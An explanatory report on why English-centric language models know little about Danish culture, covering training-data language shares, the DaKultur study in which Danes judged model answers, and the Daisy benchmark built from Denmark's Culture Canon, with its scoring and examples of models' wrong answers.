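# How well English-centric language models know Danish and other small national cultures, and why they fall short

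## How a language model comes to know about a country

Large language models are the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to produce text, a small piece at a time, from enormous collections of writing, most of it in English. Researchers call a model English-centric when most of its training text is in English, even if it can write other languages. Such a model may write good Danish but still get things wrong about Denmark, such as who composed a famous song, what guests bring to a confirmation, or how a cyclist turns left at a junction. A country's cultural knowledge consists of the facts, customs, works and unwritten rules that its people commonly share.

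To say that a model "knows" about Denmark is shorthand. The model picks up facts about the country, or fails to, as a by-product of training, and nobody enters them directly.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After every batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct next tokens more probable. Training on hundreds of sentences that place the Little Mermaid statue in Copenhagen makes "Copenhagen" the likely continuation when a text is about to name the statue's location. A fact that occurs on only two web pages affects the model's numbers much less.

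Web pages rarely name the country they are about. An American page on income tax gives the April deadline without adding "in the United States", because its readers live there. A model trained on millions of such pages will tend to answer a question that names no country as an American page would. A model's default country is the one its answers describe when the question doesn't name one.

Developers usually adapt an English-centric model to a smaller language through continued pretraining, in which they resume the same kind of training on new text, such as Danish text. Takase and Honda (2026) studied the effects of this for Japanese in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computing used to train on Japanese text, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain. Scores on translated mathematics and exam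 questions tracked the total computing used for training in all languages. The trend for culture accounts for only 57% of the variation among the models, which different groups built in different ways, and nobody has repeated the study for Danish. If the results do apply to Danish, general progress in English-centric models will improve their arithmetic in Danish sooner than their grasp of Danish customs. Continued pretraining can also weaken a model's existing abilities, and one of the Japanese adaptations scored less than half as well as its parent model on mathematics problems in Japanese.

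After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on example requests paired with good answers. These examples contain far less text than the pretraining data, so they add few facts, but they affect which facts the model states, in what language and with how much confidence.

The source of the examples therefore matters. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1.95 million examples for a model that covers all the official languages of the European Union. Some came from public collections. For less well-served languages, the developers gave a language model a document and had it write a request about the document, then an answer. They also translated existing pairs of requests and answers. A document by a Danish writer may bring in some Danish content,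 but a request for a Thanksgiving menu is still about Thanksgiving after it is translated into Danish. Researchers use the term "native data" for text or questions that speakers of a language wrote about their own setting, to distinguish them from such translations.

English dominates this stage too. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes the larger model in the same series, which its developers meant for Europeans. The model's later-training data was 60% English, 20% code, mathematics and science, and 20% all other languages combined. This stage is also becoming more important. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI systems increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

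Developers then usually adjust the model towards answers that people, or other models, rate highly. In *Daisy*, Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) suspect that this step pushes models towards cautious, general replies when a question about Danish culture requires a specific name. They did not test this hypothesis.

### How much Danish the training text contains

Most pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English. When Takase and Honda sampled 100,000 of its longer documents, English made up 43.0%, Russian 9.8% and German 6.4%. Dutch came tenth with 1.9%, and all the languages below it, including Danish, together made up 15.3%.

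Danish makes up around half a percent of the web, according to two rough estimates. W3Techs' *Usage of Danish as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) lists Danish as the language of 0.4% of websites, against 49.7% for English in W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains*. The second estimate is based on FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in over a thousand languages other than English, filtered from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Danish makes up 0.94% of its documents according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model. If 57% of the crawl is in languages other than English, Danish comes to about half a percent of the whole. The estimates count different units, websites and documents, and filtering changes the proportions, so their agreement supports only the order of magnitude.

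Developers rarely disclose what text they train their models on. *MEXA* (2024) names Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, as an exception. The model is long obsolete, but several Danish experiments build on it, and its language table is still one of the few that a large developer has published. The table, in *Llama 2* (2023), puts English at 89.70% of the training data and Danish at 0.02%. A further 8.38% has no identified language and consists partly of computer code.

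A share that small is easier to grasp as an amount. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, a total that *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) gives, so the sum is:

2,000,000,000,000 × 0.0002 = 400,000,000 Danish tokens

The table rounds to two decimals, so the true Danish share could be anywhere from 0.015% to 0.025%, or 300 to 500 million tokens. If a Danish word takes two tokens, a reasonable assumption for a model built around English, the midpoint of 400 million tokens is 200 million words, or about 2,000 novels. The training data had nearly 4,500 English tokens for every Danish one.

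These percentages are only rough. They count documents, as *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) points out, and a language's documents may be longer or shorter than average. An automatic classifier assigned the languages, and Ciosici (2020) warns in *The Danish Gigaword Project* that such tools confuse Danish with Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. Token counts can also overstate how much content a small language has. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in a language with little training text, so a billion Danish tokens may carry less content than a billion English ones.

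Other published mixtures contain more Danish, though never much. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) reprints the figures for PaLM, an earlier Google model. *MrBERT* (2026) gives the most exact recent figures, listing its training tokens by language. MrBERT is an encoder, a type of model used for search and classification rather than for writing replies, but its developers gathered text in much the same way as for models that write replies.

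| Model or survey | English | Danish | Amount of Danish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (code left out) | 78% | 0.19% | 1.4 billion tokens | *Blessing of Multilinguality* |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.02% | about 0.4 billion tokens | *Llama 2* |
| MrBERT | 67% | 0.21% | 12.7 billion tokens | *MrBERT* |
| Websites, June 2026 | 49.7% | 0.4% | no count | W3Techs |

Takase and Honda estimated the language shares of the training data for models whose developers don't publish them. They had each model generate 100,000 stretches of text from only a start marker, then identified the language of each stretch, assuming that a model given no prompt uses languages in roughly the proportions it was trained on. The estimate for English was 92.3% for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the languages outside Common Crawl's top ten together made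 up 1.7%, 7.5% and 1.0%, respectively. For Llama 2, whose language shares are public, the method ranked the languages in broadly the right order. This is a fair check on the large shares, but it provides little evidence about whether the estimate would be accurate for a share as small as the Danish one.

The scarcity of small languages on the web explains only part of these numbers. *FineWeb2* (2025) counts 28 billion Danish words in 45 million documents, and Llama 2's 200 million would be less than 1% of that. Developers also choose how much text to keep in each language, and what kind. To train EuroLLM-9B, Martins and colleagues used Wikipedia in every language, but they used books and scientific papers only in English.

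The share of training text that is in Danish is also an imperfect measure of how much of that text is about Denmark. A Danish page may be the translated catalogue of a foreign web shop, while an English page may explain the Danish pension system in detail. English pages cover famous things but mostly leave out everyday customs, which Danes writing for other Danes have little reason to explain.

### Why Danish counts as both low-resource and mid-resource

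Researchers sort languages by how much digital material exists for them, but they have no agreed thresholds and do not all count the same material. Their labels for Danish, which has about six million speakers, differ. *Simple Natural Language Processing Tools for Danish* (Derczynski, 2019) described Danish as having few resources for automatic processing, meaning the software and hand-labelled text that researchers then depended on. Nielsen and colleagues call it low- to medium-resource, and *DAKULTUR* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025) calls it mid-resource.

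Danish has a lot of online text for the language of a small country. FineWeb2 holds only about twice as many words of Indonesian, a language with some 200 million speakers. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) puts Danish in its "high" category, next to English, but the study capped every language at about a billion tokens and so did not distinguish between languages with more text than that. *Apertus* also lists Danish among 20 high-resource languages, so its developers kept only the best-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in Danish and the other languages on that list.

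Danish has very few native examples for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model how to answer. In 2025, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues published a collection of 1,038 entries, which they believe was the first in Danish. A language can thus have billions of words for pretraining but almost no native examples for this later stage.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

If someone in Aarhus asks a model in Danish which number to call when a neighbour's house is on fire, the right answer is 112.

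Suppose a user in Denmark asks a model which number to call about a fire. The model might correctly answer 112 but in clumsy Danish, with a Norwegian word or the wrong gender on a noun, and the user would still reach the fire brigade. It might instead get a fact about Denmark wrong and answer 114, the Danish police's number for non-urgent matters. Or it might write faultless Danish but answer 911, which is the emergency number in the United States.

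These failures need different remedies, although people often group them under a phrase such as "the model is bad at Danish". More Danish text of almost any kind should improve the grammar. Correcting a wrong fact requires text that contains the right one, or a way to look it up. The 911 answer may come from a model that would have answered 112 if the user had mentioned Denmark. In that case the model has the fact but makes the wrong assumption about who is asking. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong cannot distinguish the wrong fact (114) from the wrong assumption (911). Good grammar makes both errors harder to notice, and in the study by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, the Danish judges almost never rejected an answer for its language.

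Values and opinions are a separate matter. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues adopt an earlier division of culture into linguistic form, common ground (what speakers assume that others know), aboutness (what people care to talk about) and values. A model can state correctly how Denmark pays for its universities and then argue for tuition fees in a way that few Danes would. Whether that is a fault depends on whose views, if anyone's, an assistant ought to express. Looking up a fact can't settle that question, as it can for Denmark's emergency number.

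### Four candidate causes

There are several possible explanations for a language model's wrong answers about a small country. They could all be true at once, but each predicts a different experimental result.

- There may be too little text about the country. If so, additional native text should raise scores on culture-specific questions, those whose answers depend on knowing one country. It should do much less for culture-agnostic ones, such as sums. Obscure facts should also suffer more than famous ones.
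- The model may have learned the fact without being able to produce it in the language of the question. Researchers call this a problem of knowledge access. Its mark is a model that answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Nielsen and colleagues lean towards a related view, that models have very likely read the relevant pages of Danish Wikipedia and fail to retrieve what was in them.
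- Later training may pull answers towards the United States, through translated examples or through examples and ratings that take American life for granted. Here one would expect the error to shrink once the user names the country, and two models with the same pretraining to differ according to their instruction data.
- The tests may mislead. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and many benchmarks in small languages are translations from English. Takase and Honda note that MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, includes questions on American history and American law, so a Danish translation of it partly measures knowledge of America. The error can also run the other way. The questions and answers of the Danish citizenship test circulate widely online, and a model may score well on it by having memorised them.

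## DaKultur: 63 Danes judge answers about their own culture

One way to avoid translated or memorised test questions is to let Danes ask whatever they like and judge the answers themselves. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, at the IT University of Copenhagen and Aalborg University, did this with three language models through a web page open for two months. The resulting collection, DaKultur, contains 1,038 answers judged by 63 people.

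### How the judging worked

Each participant typed a question or a task about Danish culture, and all three models answered at once. The page showed the answers in random order, labelled only by number. The participant gave each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and could add a comment. In the paper's illustration of the page, someone asks for the easiest way to get around Copenhagen, and one answer, which amounts to "have a bike", has the comment "not possible for everyone". A model's acceptance rate is the share of its answers that received a thumbs-up.

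Each prompt received three answers, so the 1,038 judgements come from 346 prompts, or five to six per person. In trial runs, people had chatted with the models as they would with a human helper. But the models could handle only a single exchange, and they often answered openings such as "Could you tell me about...?" with just "Yes, I can". The final instructions therefore asked for one question or task at a time. The same models would probably have done worse in ordinary conversation than the published rates suggest.

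Five other Danish speakers then divided up the prompts. They checked whether each prompt depended on a Danish setting, and 94.5% did. They also sorted the prompts into twelve topics: arts, education, food, geography, language, lifestyle, norms, politics, traditions, transport, trivia and work. Food and traditions had the most prompts, with 66 and 51, while work had only nine.

Many of the prompts would never appear in a test translated from English. One participant asked "can I serve herring on french bread?" (the custom is rye bread). Another asked "what do you do with a 25-year-old who's single?" (friends cover the person in cinnamon). The question "Can you turn left on a bicycle at a traffic light?" concerns a Danish rule that cyclists must first ride straight across and then wait on the far side. Others asked what year Southern Jutland was reunited with Denmark (1920) or how to ask a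 manager for a raise.

Most participants asked directly for knowledge. Few described an awkward social situation for the model to resolve, which takes longer to write, and participants avoided politically and morally charged subjects. DaKultur therefore covers what Danes assume other Danes know, but covers little about their values. The paper also doesn't measure how often two Danes would agree about the same answer, because participants judged the replies to their own questions.

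### Three models with one parent

All three models descend from Llama 2 7B, the smallest version of Llama 2, with seven billion parameters. For the first, the researchers instruction-tuned Meta's pretrained model in Danish. For the second, they gave the same Danish tuning to Meta's chat version, which was already instruction-tuned. For the third, SnakModel, they continued pretraining on Danish text before the Danish tuning.

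*Lessons Learned from Training an Open Danish Large Language Model* (Zhang, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of training data. The tuning set has 3.7 million requests with answers, nearly all from the Aya Collection, a large public dataset. Software had translated the examples from English, and language models had written some of the English originals. The team would have liked examples written by Danes, but the hand-written part of Aya contained fewer than 100 in Danish. Tuning on the translated set did at least make both versions of Llama 2 answer in Danish, even when someone asked in English. Without it, they answered free-form prompts in English.

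For SnakModel's continued pretraining, Zhang and colleagues gathered 24.6 billion words from web crawls, newspapers, Wikipedia, parliamentary speeches, EU publications, film subtitles and social media. They removed text that a classifier did not recognise as Danish, then removed duplicates, and had 13.6 billion words left. Training took 93 days on four graphics processors. Each of its 12,500 steps covered 512 stretches of text, each 4,096 tokens long:

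12,500 × 512 × 4,096 ≈ 26.2 billion tokens

That is about two tokens per Danish word, and some 65 times the 400 million Danish tokens that Llama 2 had probably seen before.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call this text native data, which is broadly right, although film subtitles are mostly translations. Two general web crawls supplied over 90% of the words that passed the language filter, and nobody selected their pages for being about Denmark.

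### What the judges accepted

Participants accepted 42.4% of SnakModel's answers, 15.0% of the tuned chat version's and 13.9% of the tuned plain model's. The last two differ by about four answers out of 346, so Meta's own chat training made no visible difference to how well the model handled Danish culture. SnakModel's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could shift its rate by about five points either way if the judgements were independent, and by somewhat more since each person judged several answers.

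Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also tested the models on ScandEval, a set of automatic benchmarks for the Scandinavian languages. The scales in the table below differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Llama 2, plain | Plain, with translated tuning | Llama 2, chat | Chat, with translated tuning | SnakModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting ungrammatical Danish | 33.4 | 36.1 | 47.4 | 43.4 | 52.9 |
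| Common sense (translated from English) | 29.8 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Question answering (translated from English) | 63.5 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| Danish idioms | 38.6 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 57.3 | 71.1 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | 57.7 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 71.9 |
| Answers accepted by Danes (%) | not judged | 13.9 | not judged | 15.0 | 42.4 |

SnakModel did better than the other two models on every topic, but the size of its lead varied. On food and traditions, its acceptance rate was more than ten times theirs, mainly because the judges accepted almost none of the other models' answers. Even if the judges had accepted all 66 of SnakModel's answers about food, a ratio of ten would leave each of the other models with at most six accepted answers, so a few different verdicts would change the ratio a great deal.

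Gains were also larger for everyday life and unwritten rules than for trivia, geography and politics, as one would expect if English pages mostly leave out everyday customs. But SnakModel may only have become better at sounding sensible to Danes, which would help with advice on what to bring to the beach but not with questions about a year or a party leader, where answers are either right or wrong.

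The judges rejected answers because facts were wrong or missing, and almost never because the Danish was faulty. This observation comes from reading the material, not from a count, but it agrees with the scores. Models tuned on translated data wrote acceptable Danish but still failed on content about 85% of the time. DaKultur doesn't sort the rejected answers further, so it can't show how often the models assumed the wrong country.

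### What translated data adds

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude from these results that translated data is not enough to give a model much cultural knowledge. The citizenship scores support this conclusion, since translated tuning raised the plain model by 0.8 points and the chat version by 0.4. The questions come from official tests of 2016 to 2023, which Dan Saattrup Nielsen collected in *danish-citizen-tests*. The set has 720 questions, so 0.8 points is about six of them. Zhang and colleagues report a slightly lower starting score for the plain model, 57.05, which makes its gain 1.4 points, still very little.

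The starting scores were not impressive either. The official test paper, *Indfødsretsprøven* (2025), offers two or three options for each question, so guessing alone would get between a third and a half of the answers right.

The idiom scores fit the conclusion less well. The same tuning on translated data raised them by 10.5 and 10.6 points. For the plain model, that closed about a third of the gap to SnakModel, and the translations were the only new Danish text. If knowing what Danes mean by an expression counts as cultural knowledge, translated data seems to have supplied a fair amount of it.

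The 3.7 million examples of following instructions may well have instead made clearer what kind of answer a question calls for. Sørensen, Nimb and colleagues (2025), in *The Danish Idiom Dataset*, built a test of Danish idioms to replace a similar one that had become unavailable over licensing. Each idiom comes with four possible meanings: the dictionary's, a literal misreading, a wrong figurative meaning, and the meaning of an unrelated idiom. They gave it to ChatGPT 4o-mini with two wordings of the question. The wording that used dictionary terms such as "fixed expression" scored 75.7%, about ten points more than the plain one, mostly because the model picked fewer literal misreadings. The dictionary terms made clearer what kind of answer the question called for, without teaching the model any Danish idioms.

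Many Danish idioms have a close English equivalent. *Brændt barn skyr ilden* is nearly word for word "a burnt child avoids the fire", and a model with better Danish can match it to a saying it learned in English. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors* (Pedersen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Llama on 150 Danish metaphors and idioms. Both models explained those that exist in English far better than those peculiar to Danish. When Sørensen and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to explain idioms in its own words, most of the worst answers concerned idioms without an exact English equivalent. The model explained *køre med klatten*, which means to excel at something, as going along for the ride.

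So the ten points could come largely from better test-taking and from idioms shared with English. Splitting the DaKultur models' idiom scores into shared and purely Danish expressions would do much to settle this, but Müller-Eberstein and colleagues don't report that split. Their conclusion holds for facts about Danish society but remains open for idioms.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that translated data helps more when a model has first trained on Danish text. Instruction tuning on 3.7 million translated examples raised Llama 2's score on the citizenship questions by about one point. The same examples raised SnakModel's score from 60.9 to 71.9 after its continued pretraining on Danish. Since the examples were the same, they probably helped SnakModel access what it had already learned from the Danish text.

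SnakModel's question-answering scores are independent evidence that it needed such help. They fell from 61.9 to around 20 within the first 2,000 steps of continued pretraining, while its scores for idioms and citizenship were rising. The finished model scored 64.7. Continued pretraining on running text had apparently disrupted its ability to answer in the form the test required, and the translated examples restored it. The 60.9 may therefore understate what the untuned model had learned.

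Developers of Danish models have reason to keep translated instructions, even if native ones work better. In these experiments the two helped in different ways, and the best citizenship score came from using both.

DaKultur is good evidence that a large amount of Danish text helps, but it can't separate the benefit of Danish authorship from the benefit of quantity. SnakModel received 13.6 billion words that the other models did not. Even at a generous 200 words per example, the translated tuning set would come to 740 million words, about a twentieth of that. SnakModel's extra words were also running text, while the tuning set consisted of requests and answers. No model in the study received billions of words of translated running text, and none received instructions originally written in Danish. Still, it is hard to see how translated American web pages would have taught a model about herring.

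More text of the same kind might not have helped much. Zhang and colleagues saw the idiom and citizenship scores rise over the first 4,000 to 6,000 training steps and then level off. By then the model had processed 8 to 13 billion tokens, at most half of the total. A larger model might have kept improving.

### Better knowledge or better Danish?

SnakModel improved in language as well as knowledge, and was the best of the three models at spotting ungrammatical Danish, scoring 52.9 against 43.4 and 36.1. Perhaps the judges preferred its answers because it interpreted their questions more accurately. A model that misinterprets a question can answer wrongly even when its training covered the relevant fact. The judges didn't mention grammar, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since they saw only what the models wrote.

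Better comprehension may explain some of SnakModel's lead with the Danish judges, but knowledge is the likelier explanation for most of it. The Danish tests of common sense and question answering also require comprehension, and the three judged models scored within about two points of one another on them. The models differed widely only on the grammar, idiom and citizenship tests. The grammar score is suspect, because Zhang and colleagues found many of that test's sentences, in their original form, in SnakModel's training text. They searched for passages from all the benchmarks and report no such overlap for the idiom or citizenship questions.

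### Who the judges were, and how old the models are

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues advertised the study mainly at universities and other higher education institutions. Of the 63 participants, 25 had grown up in the Capital Region and only three in North Jutland. All reported ages were between 20 and 70. Equal numbers of men and women took part, 28 of each. Women asked more about food, lifestyle, education and norms, while men asked more about politics, trivia and geography.

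Younger participants and those from the capital accepted a slightly higher share of answers. The sample was small and participants chose their own questions, so this may reflect the subjects they picked as much as any bias in the models. A fisherman in Skagen or a pensioner on Lolland might ask about customs that none of these 63 people thought of. Such gaps should affect the acceptance rates more than the models' ranking, since all three were given the same prompts.

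The 42.4% acceptance rate doesn't show how often a current assistant gives Danish users a satisfactory answer, because Llama 2 is obsolete and its seven-billion-parameter version was small even when it was new. The lasting result is the difference between models with the same parent and size, where the clearest change was the added Danish text. That comparison covers only one parent model and one language. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose Llama 2 for practical reasons of data and computing, and hope others will repeat the work on more models. A newer parent model with much more Danish in its original training would have less to gain from adding more.

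DaKultur also reports that the human judgments agreed better with the idiom, citizenship and grammar tests than with the translated benchmarks, and suggests that small native tests might replace costly human judges. That hope is reasonable, but the comparison covers only three models, two of them almost tied, so any test that happens to put SnakModel well ahead will seem to agree with the judges.

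### Is a question about café orders a question about culture?

Nielsen and colleagues, who built the Daisy benchmark from Denmark's official canon of cultural works, object to DaKultur's prompts. In their view, *Hvad bestiller danskerne på en cafe?* ("What do Danes order at a café?") invites a stereotype. A question about whether people may gather mushrooms in the woods is about the law, and a request to plan a cool day outdoors in Copenhagen calls for a travel guide. *Kender du Faser?* ("Do you know Faser?") seems to refer to a niche piece of recent pop culture.

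Their most serious example is *Hvordan er danske familier?* ("What are Danish families like?"). Any confident answer has to gloss over differences of class, region and generation. Nielsen and colleagues ask whether a culturally competent model should generalise this way or resist doing so. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of answer, and a judge may well reward the flattering cliché.

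Part of the objection depends on a narrow idea of culture. The rules on picking mushrooms in a forest differ from country to country, and someone foraging in Denmark needs the Danish ones. A study of small countries should detect when a model gives another country's rules, whether or not we call that knowledge cultural. Nielsen and colleagues concede that their own canon favours officially approved heritage over everyday practice. They also write approvingly of BLEnD, a benchmark about daily life in 16 countries, which covers the same kind of topic as the café question.

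The point about stereotypes is harder to answer. All three models received the same vague prompts, so the prompts don't favour SnakModel by design. But SnakModel's gains were larger on lifestyle and norms, where a stereotype is hard to tell from knowledge, than on trivia, geography and politics, where judges could check answers more easily. SnakModel led on those topics too, so the ranking of the models is probably right, but the size of its lead may be overstated. Nielsen and colleagues quote only a handful of the 346 prompts and don't count how many are vague, but the collection is public, so anyone who reads Danish could remove the vague prompts and recalculate the acceptance rates.

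## Danish fact tests: the Culture Canon and the citizenship test

Questions with one right answer leave less room for stereotypes than questions about what Danes order at a café. Nielsen and colleagues wrote 741 single-answer questions for their benchmark, Daisy, which came out in January 2026. The best of the five models they tested scored 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Danish citizenship test, the much older Llama 2 answered more than half the questions correctly. Much of that difference comes from how the two tests are formatted and scored, so neither result directly measures how much a model knows about Denmark.

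### How a model wrote the Daisy questions

Daisy's subjects come from the Culture Canon, a list of 108 works that the Danish government commissioned in 2005 and the Ministry of Culture published in 2006. Committees of experts chose the works from architecture, visual arts, design and crafts, film, literature, music and theatre. The oldest works date from about 1300 BCE, and the list also includes pop songs. The government intended schools to teach from it.

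Nielsen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the Wikipedia page on each work and told it to write five varied questions with short, definite answers. They ruled out yes-or-no answers, lists and explanations. The sample questions in their prompt included one about the year the equestrian statue of Frederik V went up in Copenhagen (1771) and one about the name of the small village near Glorup with a row of cottage-style houses (Svindinge).

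They left out six entries that had no web page and one that was incomplete. Other entries contain several works, such as a set of four revue numbers, and each work has its own questions. At five questions a page, the 741 questions would come from about 148 pages.

A single annotator, a native Danish speaker with a background in anthropology, then checked that every question and answer was factually correct and made sense to someone who had not seen the page. Gemma produced 741 pairs and the finished benchmark also has 741, so the annotator evidently corrected faulty pairs rather than discarding them.

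At least one ambiguous question remained after the check, about when *Vor Frue Kirke* ("Our Lady's Church") was built. Several Danish churches have that name. Copenhagen's dates from 1829, and Kalundborg's is medieval. One model answered 1829 and three gave medieval dates, and any of these answers could be right for one of the churches. A second annotator might have caught this, and would also have shown how often two careful Danes disagree about an answer.

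Nielsen and colleagues deliberately made many of the questions hard. They wanted to cover both central and peripheral facts about each work, so some questions ask for a painting's measurements or the number of notes in a piece of music.

### Scores and wrong answers

All five models are open, so anyone can download them. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. F1 and BLEU both measure how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the stored answer.

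| Model | Developer | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.268 | 0.166 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 0.211 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Mistral | 0.202 | 0.124 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 0.193 | 0.123 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 0.112 | 0.062 |

With 741 questions, an F1 score could vary by roughly 0.03 in either direction by chance. Llama's lead is larger than that, but the order of GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral and Gemma could be due to chance. GPT-OSS 20B sometimes reasoned for more than 2,000 tokens without reaching an answer, and Nielsen and colleagues dropped its response in those cases.

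The sample answers that they publish are more informative than the averages:

| Question | Correct answer | Some wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Panton chair? | Verner Panton | Hanna Panton (GPT-OSS 20B) |
| Who wrote the hymn *De levendes land*? | N.F.S. Grundtvig | Thomas Kingo (Gemma), Niels Bjerre (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| Who wrote the *Telegraph Galop*? | H.C. Lumbye | Carl Nielsen (Gemma), B.S. Ingemann (Mistral) |
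| Who wrote *Ditte Menneskebarn*? | Martin Andersen Nexø | Martin A. Hansen (GPT-OSS 120B), Jens Peter Jacobsen (GPT-OSS 20B) |
| Who made the sculpture *Stående kvinde*? | Astrid Noack | Jens Galschiøt (GPT-OSS 120B), Barbara Hepworth (Gemma) |
| Which Shu-bi-dua album includes the song "Danmark"? | *78'eren* | *Shu-bi-dua 4* (Mistral), *Shu-bi-dua 7* (Llama) |
| When did publication of *Flora Danica* begin? | 1761 | 1791 (GPT-OSS 20B), 1605 (Gemma) |

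Most of the wrong names belong to Danes, often famous ones in the right profession. Kingo wrote hymns, and Carl Nielsen is Denmark's best-known composer. Three of the five models credited Lars Lilholt's song *Kald det kærlighed* to Rasmus Seebach, a pop star whose first album came out in 2009, three years after the canon. When a model has learned the right name only weakly, it seems to give a more common name of the same kind. Barbara Hepworth, an English sculptor, is an exception. Unlike the 911 answer, these are errors of fact, since the questions mention Danish works in Danish, which leaves little doubt about the country.

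Some answers were much further off. Gemma attributed a poem to Holger Danske, a legendary hero said to sleep beneath Kronborg Castle. The five models gave five different answers when asked who composed the music for *Gå med i lunden*, including the name of a man who was prime minister in 1909.

The prompt told the models to give only the answer, which left little room to express doubt. A chat assistant might tell a user that it wasn't sure who wrote a song, which would be much better for the user than an invented name like Hanna Panton. Daisy doesn't measure how often that would happen.

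### How the score treats a short name

F1 compares two sets of words, those in the model's answer and those in the stored answer. Before comparing them, the scoring program removes capital letters, punctuation and articles. It then calculates:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the stored answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

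Precision falls when the model adds words that aren't in the stored answer, and recall falls when it leaves out words from the stored answer. An identical answer scores 1, and an answer with no words in common scores 0. The benchmark's overall F1 is the average over all questions.

People's names can upset this calculation. Nielsen and colleagues told Gemma to write names in full when it created the questions, and the prompt gives "Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig" as the required form for Grundtvig. But the prompt for the models taking the test told them to name people as Danish texts usually do, which for Grundtvig means "N.F.S. Grundtvig". Suppose the annotator left the full name as the stored answer. Without its punctuation, the model's answer becomes two words, "nfs grundtvig", and only one of them matches:

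precision = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50

recall = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33

The correct answer would score 0.33. "Grundtvig" alone would score 0.40 because it has no unmatched word. "Hanna Panton", who doesn't exist, would score 0.50 because one of the two words matches "Verner Panton".

This problem arises only when the stored answer is the long formal name of someone usually known by a shorter one. Many of Daisy's answers are years, places or titles instead. A similar problem arises when a model answers in a sentence. When asked what the *Fingerplan* is a plan for, GPT-OSS 120B replied that it covers overall urban and transport development in the capital region. That is a good description, but most of its words would lower its score if the stored answer were only two or three words long.

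Nielsen and colleagues looked through the outputs and judged the measure good enough. They preferred it to requiring an exact match, which would mark an answer wrong over a misplaced apostrophe. The measure probably ranks the models fairly, since they all received the same instructions. But Llama's score of 0.268 doesn't mean it got 26.8% of the questions right, because some correct answers and some wrong ones received partial credit.

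BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, is even harder to interpret here. It counts matching runs of one to four words, but a two-word name has no runs of three or four. Nielsen and colleagues used a standard correction for short texts that fills in small values for the missing runs, so even a perfect answer of "Verner Panton" scores well below 1.

### Do the low scores point to weakly learned facts?

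All five models do poorly on these questions, even though the questions come from Wikipedia and the models almost certainly trained on Danish Wikipedia. If they had memorised that text, they should have done well. Nielsen and colleagues infer that training gave the facts too little weight, blurred them into something more general, or stored them in a way that the models can't reliably use.

A model gets the same low score on Daisy's open questions whether it never learned a fact or learned it but can't recall it. A multiple-choice version could help separate the two cases, since a model that picks out Astrid Noack from four sculptors has learned something about her even if it can't produce her name unaided.

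The poor scores are also less surprising than the argument implies, because a fact that appears on only one or two pages barely affects a model. A shortage of text about Danish works would explain the low scores on minor works without any special failure of retrieval.

Gemma's results show that the difficulty is in recall. It wrote the questions and first drafts of the answers from Wikipedia pages, but without those pages it scored 0.193 on the same questions and dated *Flora Danica* a century and a half too early. So it reads Danish well enough to find such facts on a page, though the annotator corrected some of its question-answer pairs, and Nielsen and colleagues don't say how many.

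It is less clear whether Llama's low score has anything to do with Denmark, because Nielsen and colleagues did not compare Denmark with another country. They could have run the same procedure on Wikipedia pages about American or Dutch works of similar fame. If Llama also scored about 0.27 on those, Daisy would show that models are bad at details about works of art from any country. A much higher score on the American works would be evidence of a Danish disadvantage.

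They also have no human scores. They describe knowledge of the canon as real cultural competence, not obscure trivia, which is fair for the question of who wrote *Ditte Menneskebarn* but hard to justify for the number of notes in a composition. Most Danes would surely fail many of the questions without looking anything up, and some of the five models might well beat them. Separate scores for central and peripheral questions would help, because not knowing the author of a famous novel is a more serious gap than not knowing the size of a painting.

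The proposed causes are still guesses. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that Danish material is a weak signal in the training data, that artificial training text may play a part, and that later training towards highly rated answers makes models cautious and general. The published samples count against the last idea, because the models nearly always gave a specific name or year, without hesitation even when it was wrong. Google publishes versions of Gemma 3 from before and after this training, so comparing them on Daisy would test the idea directly.

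### Size and training mixture

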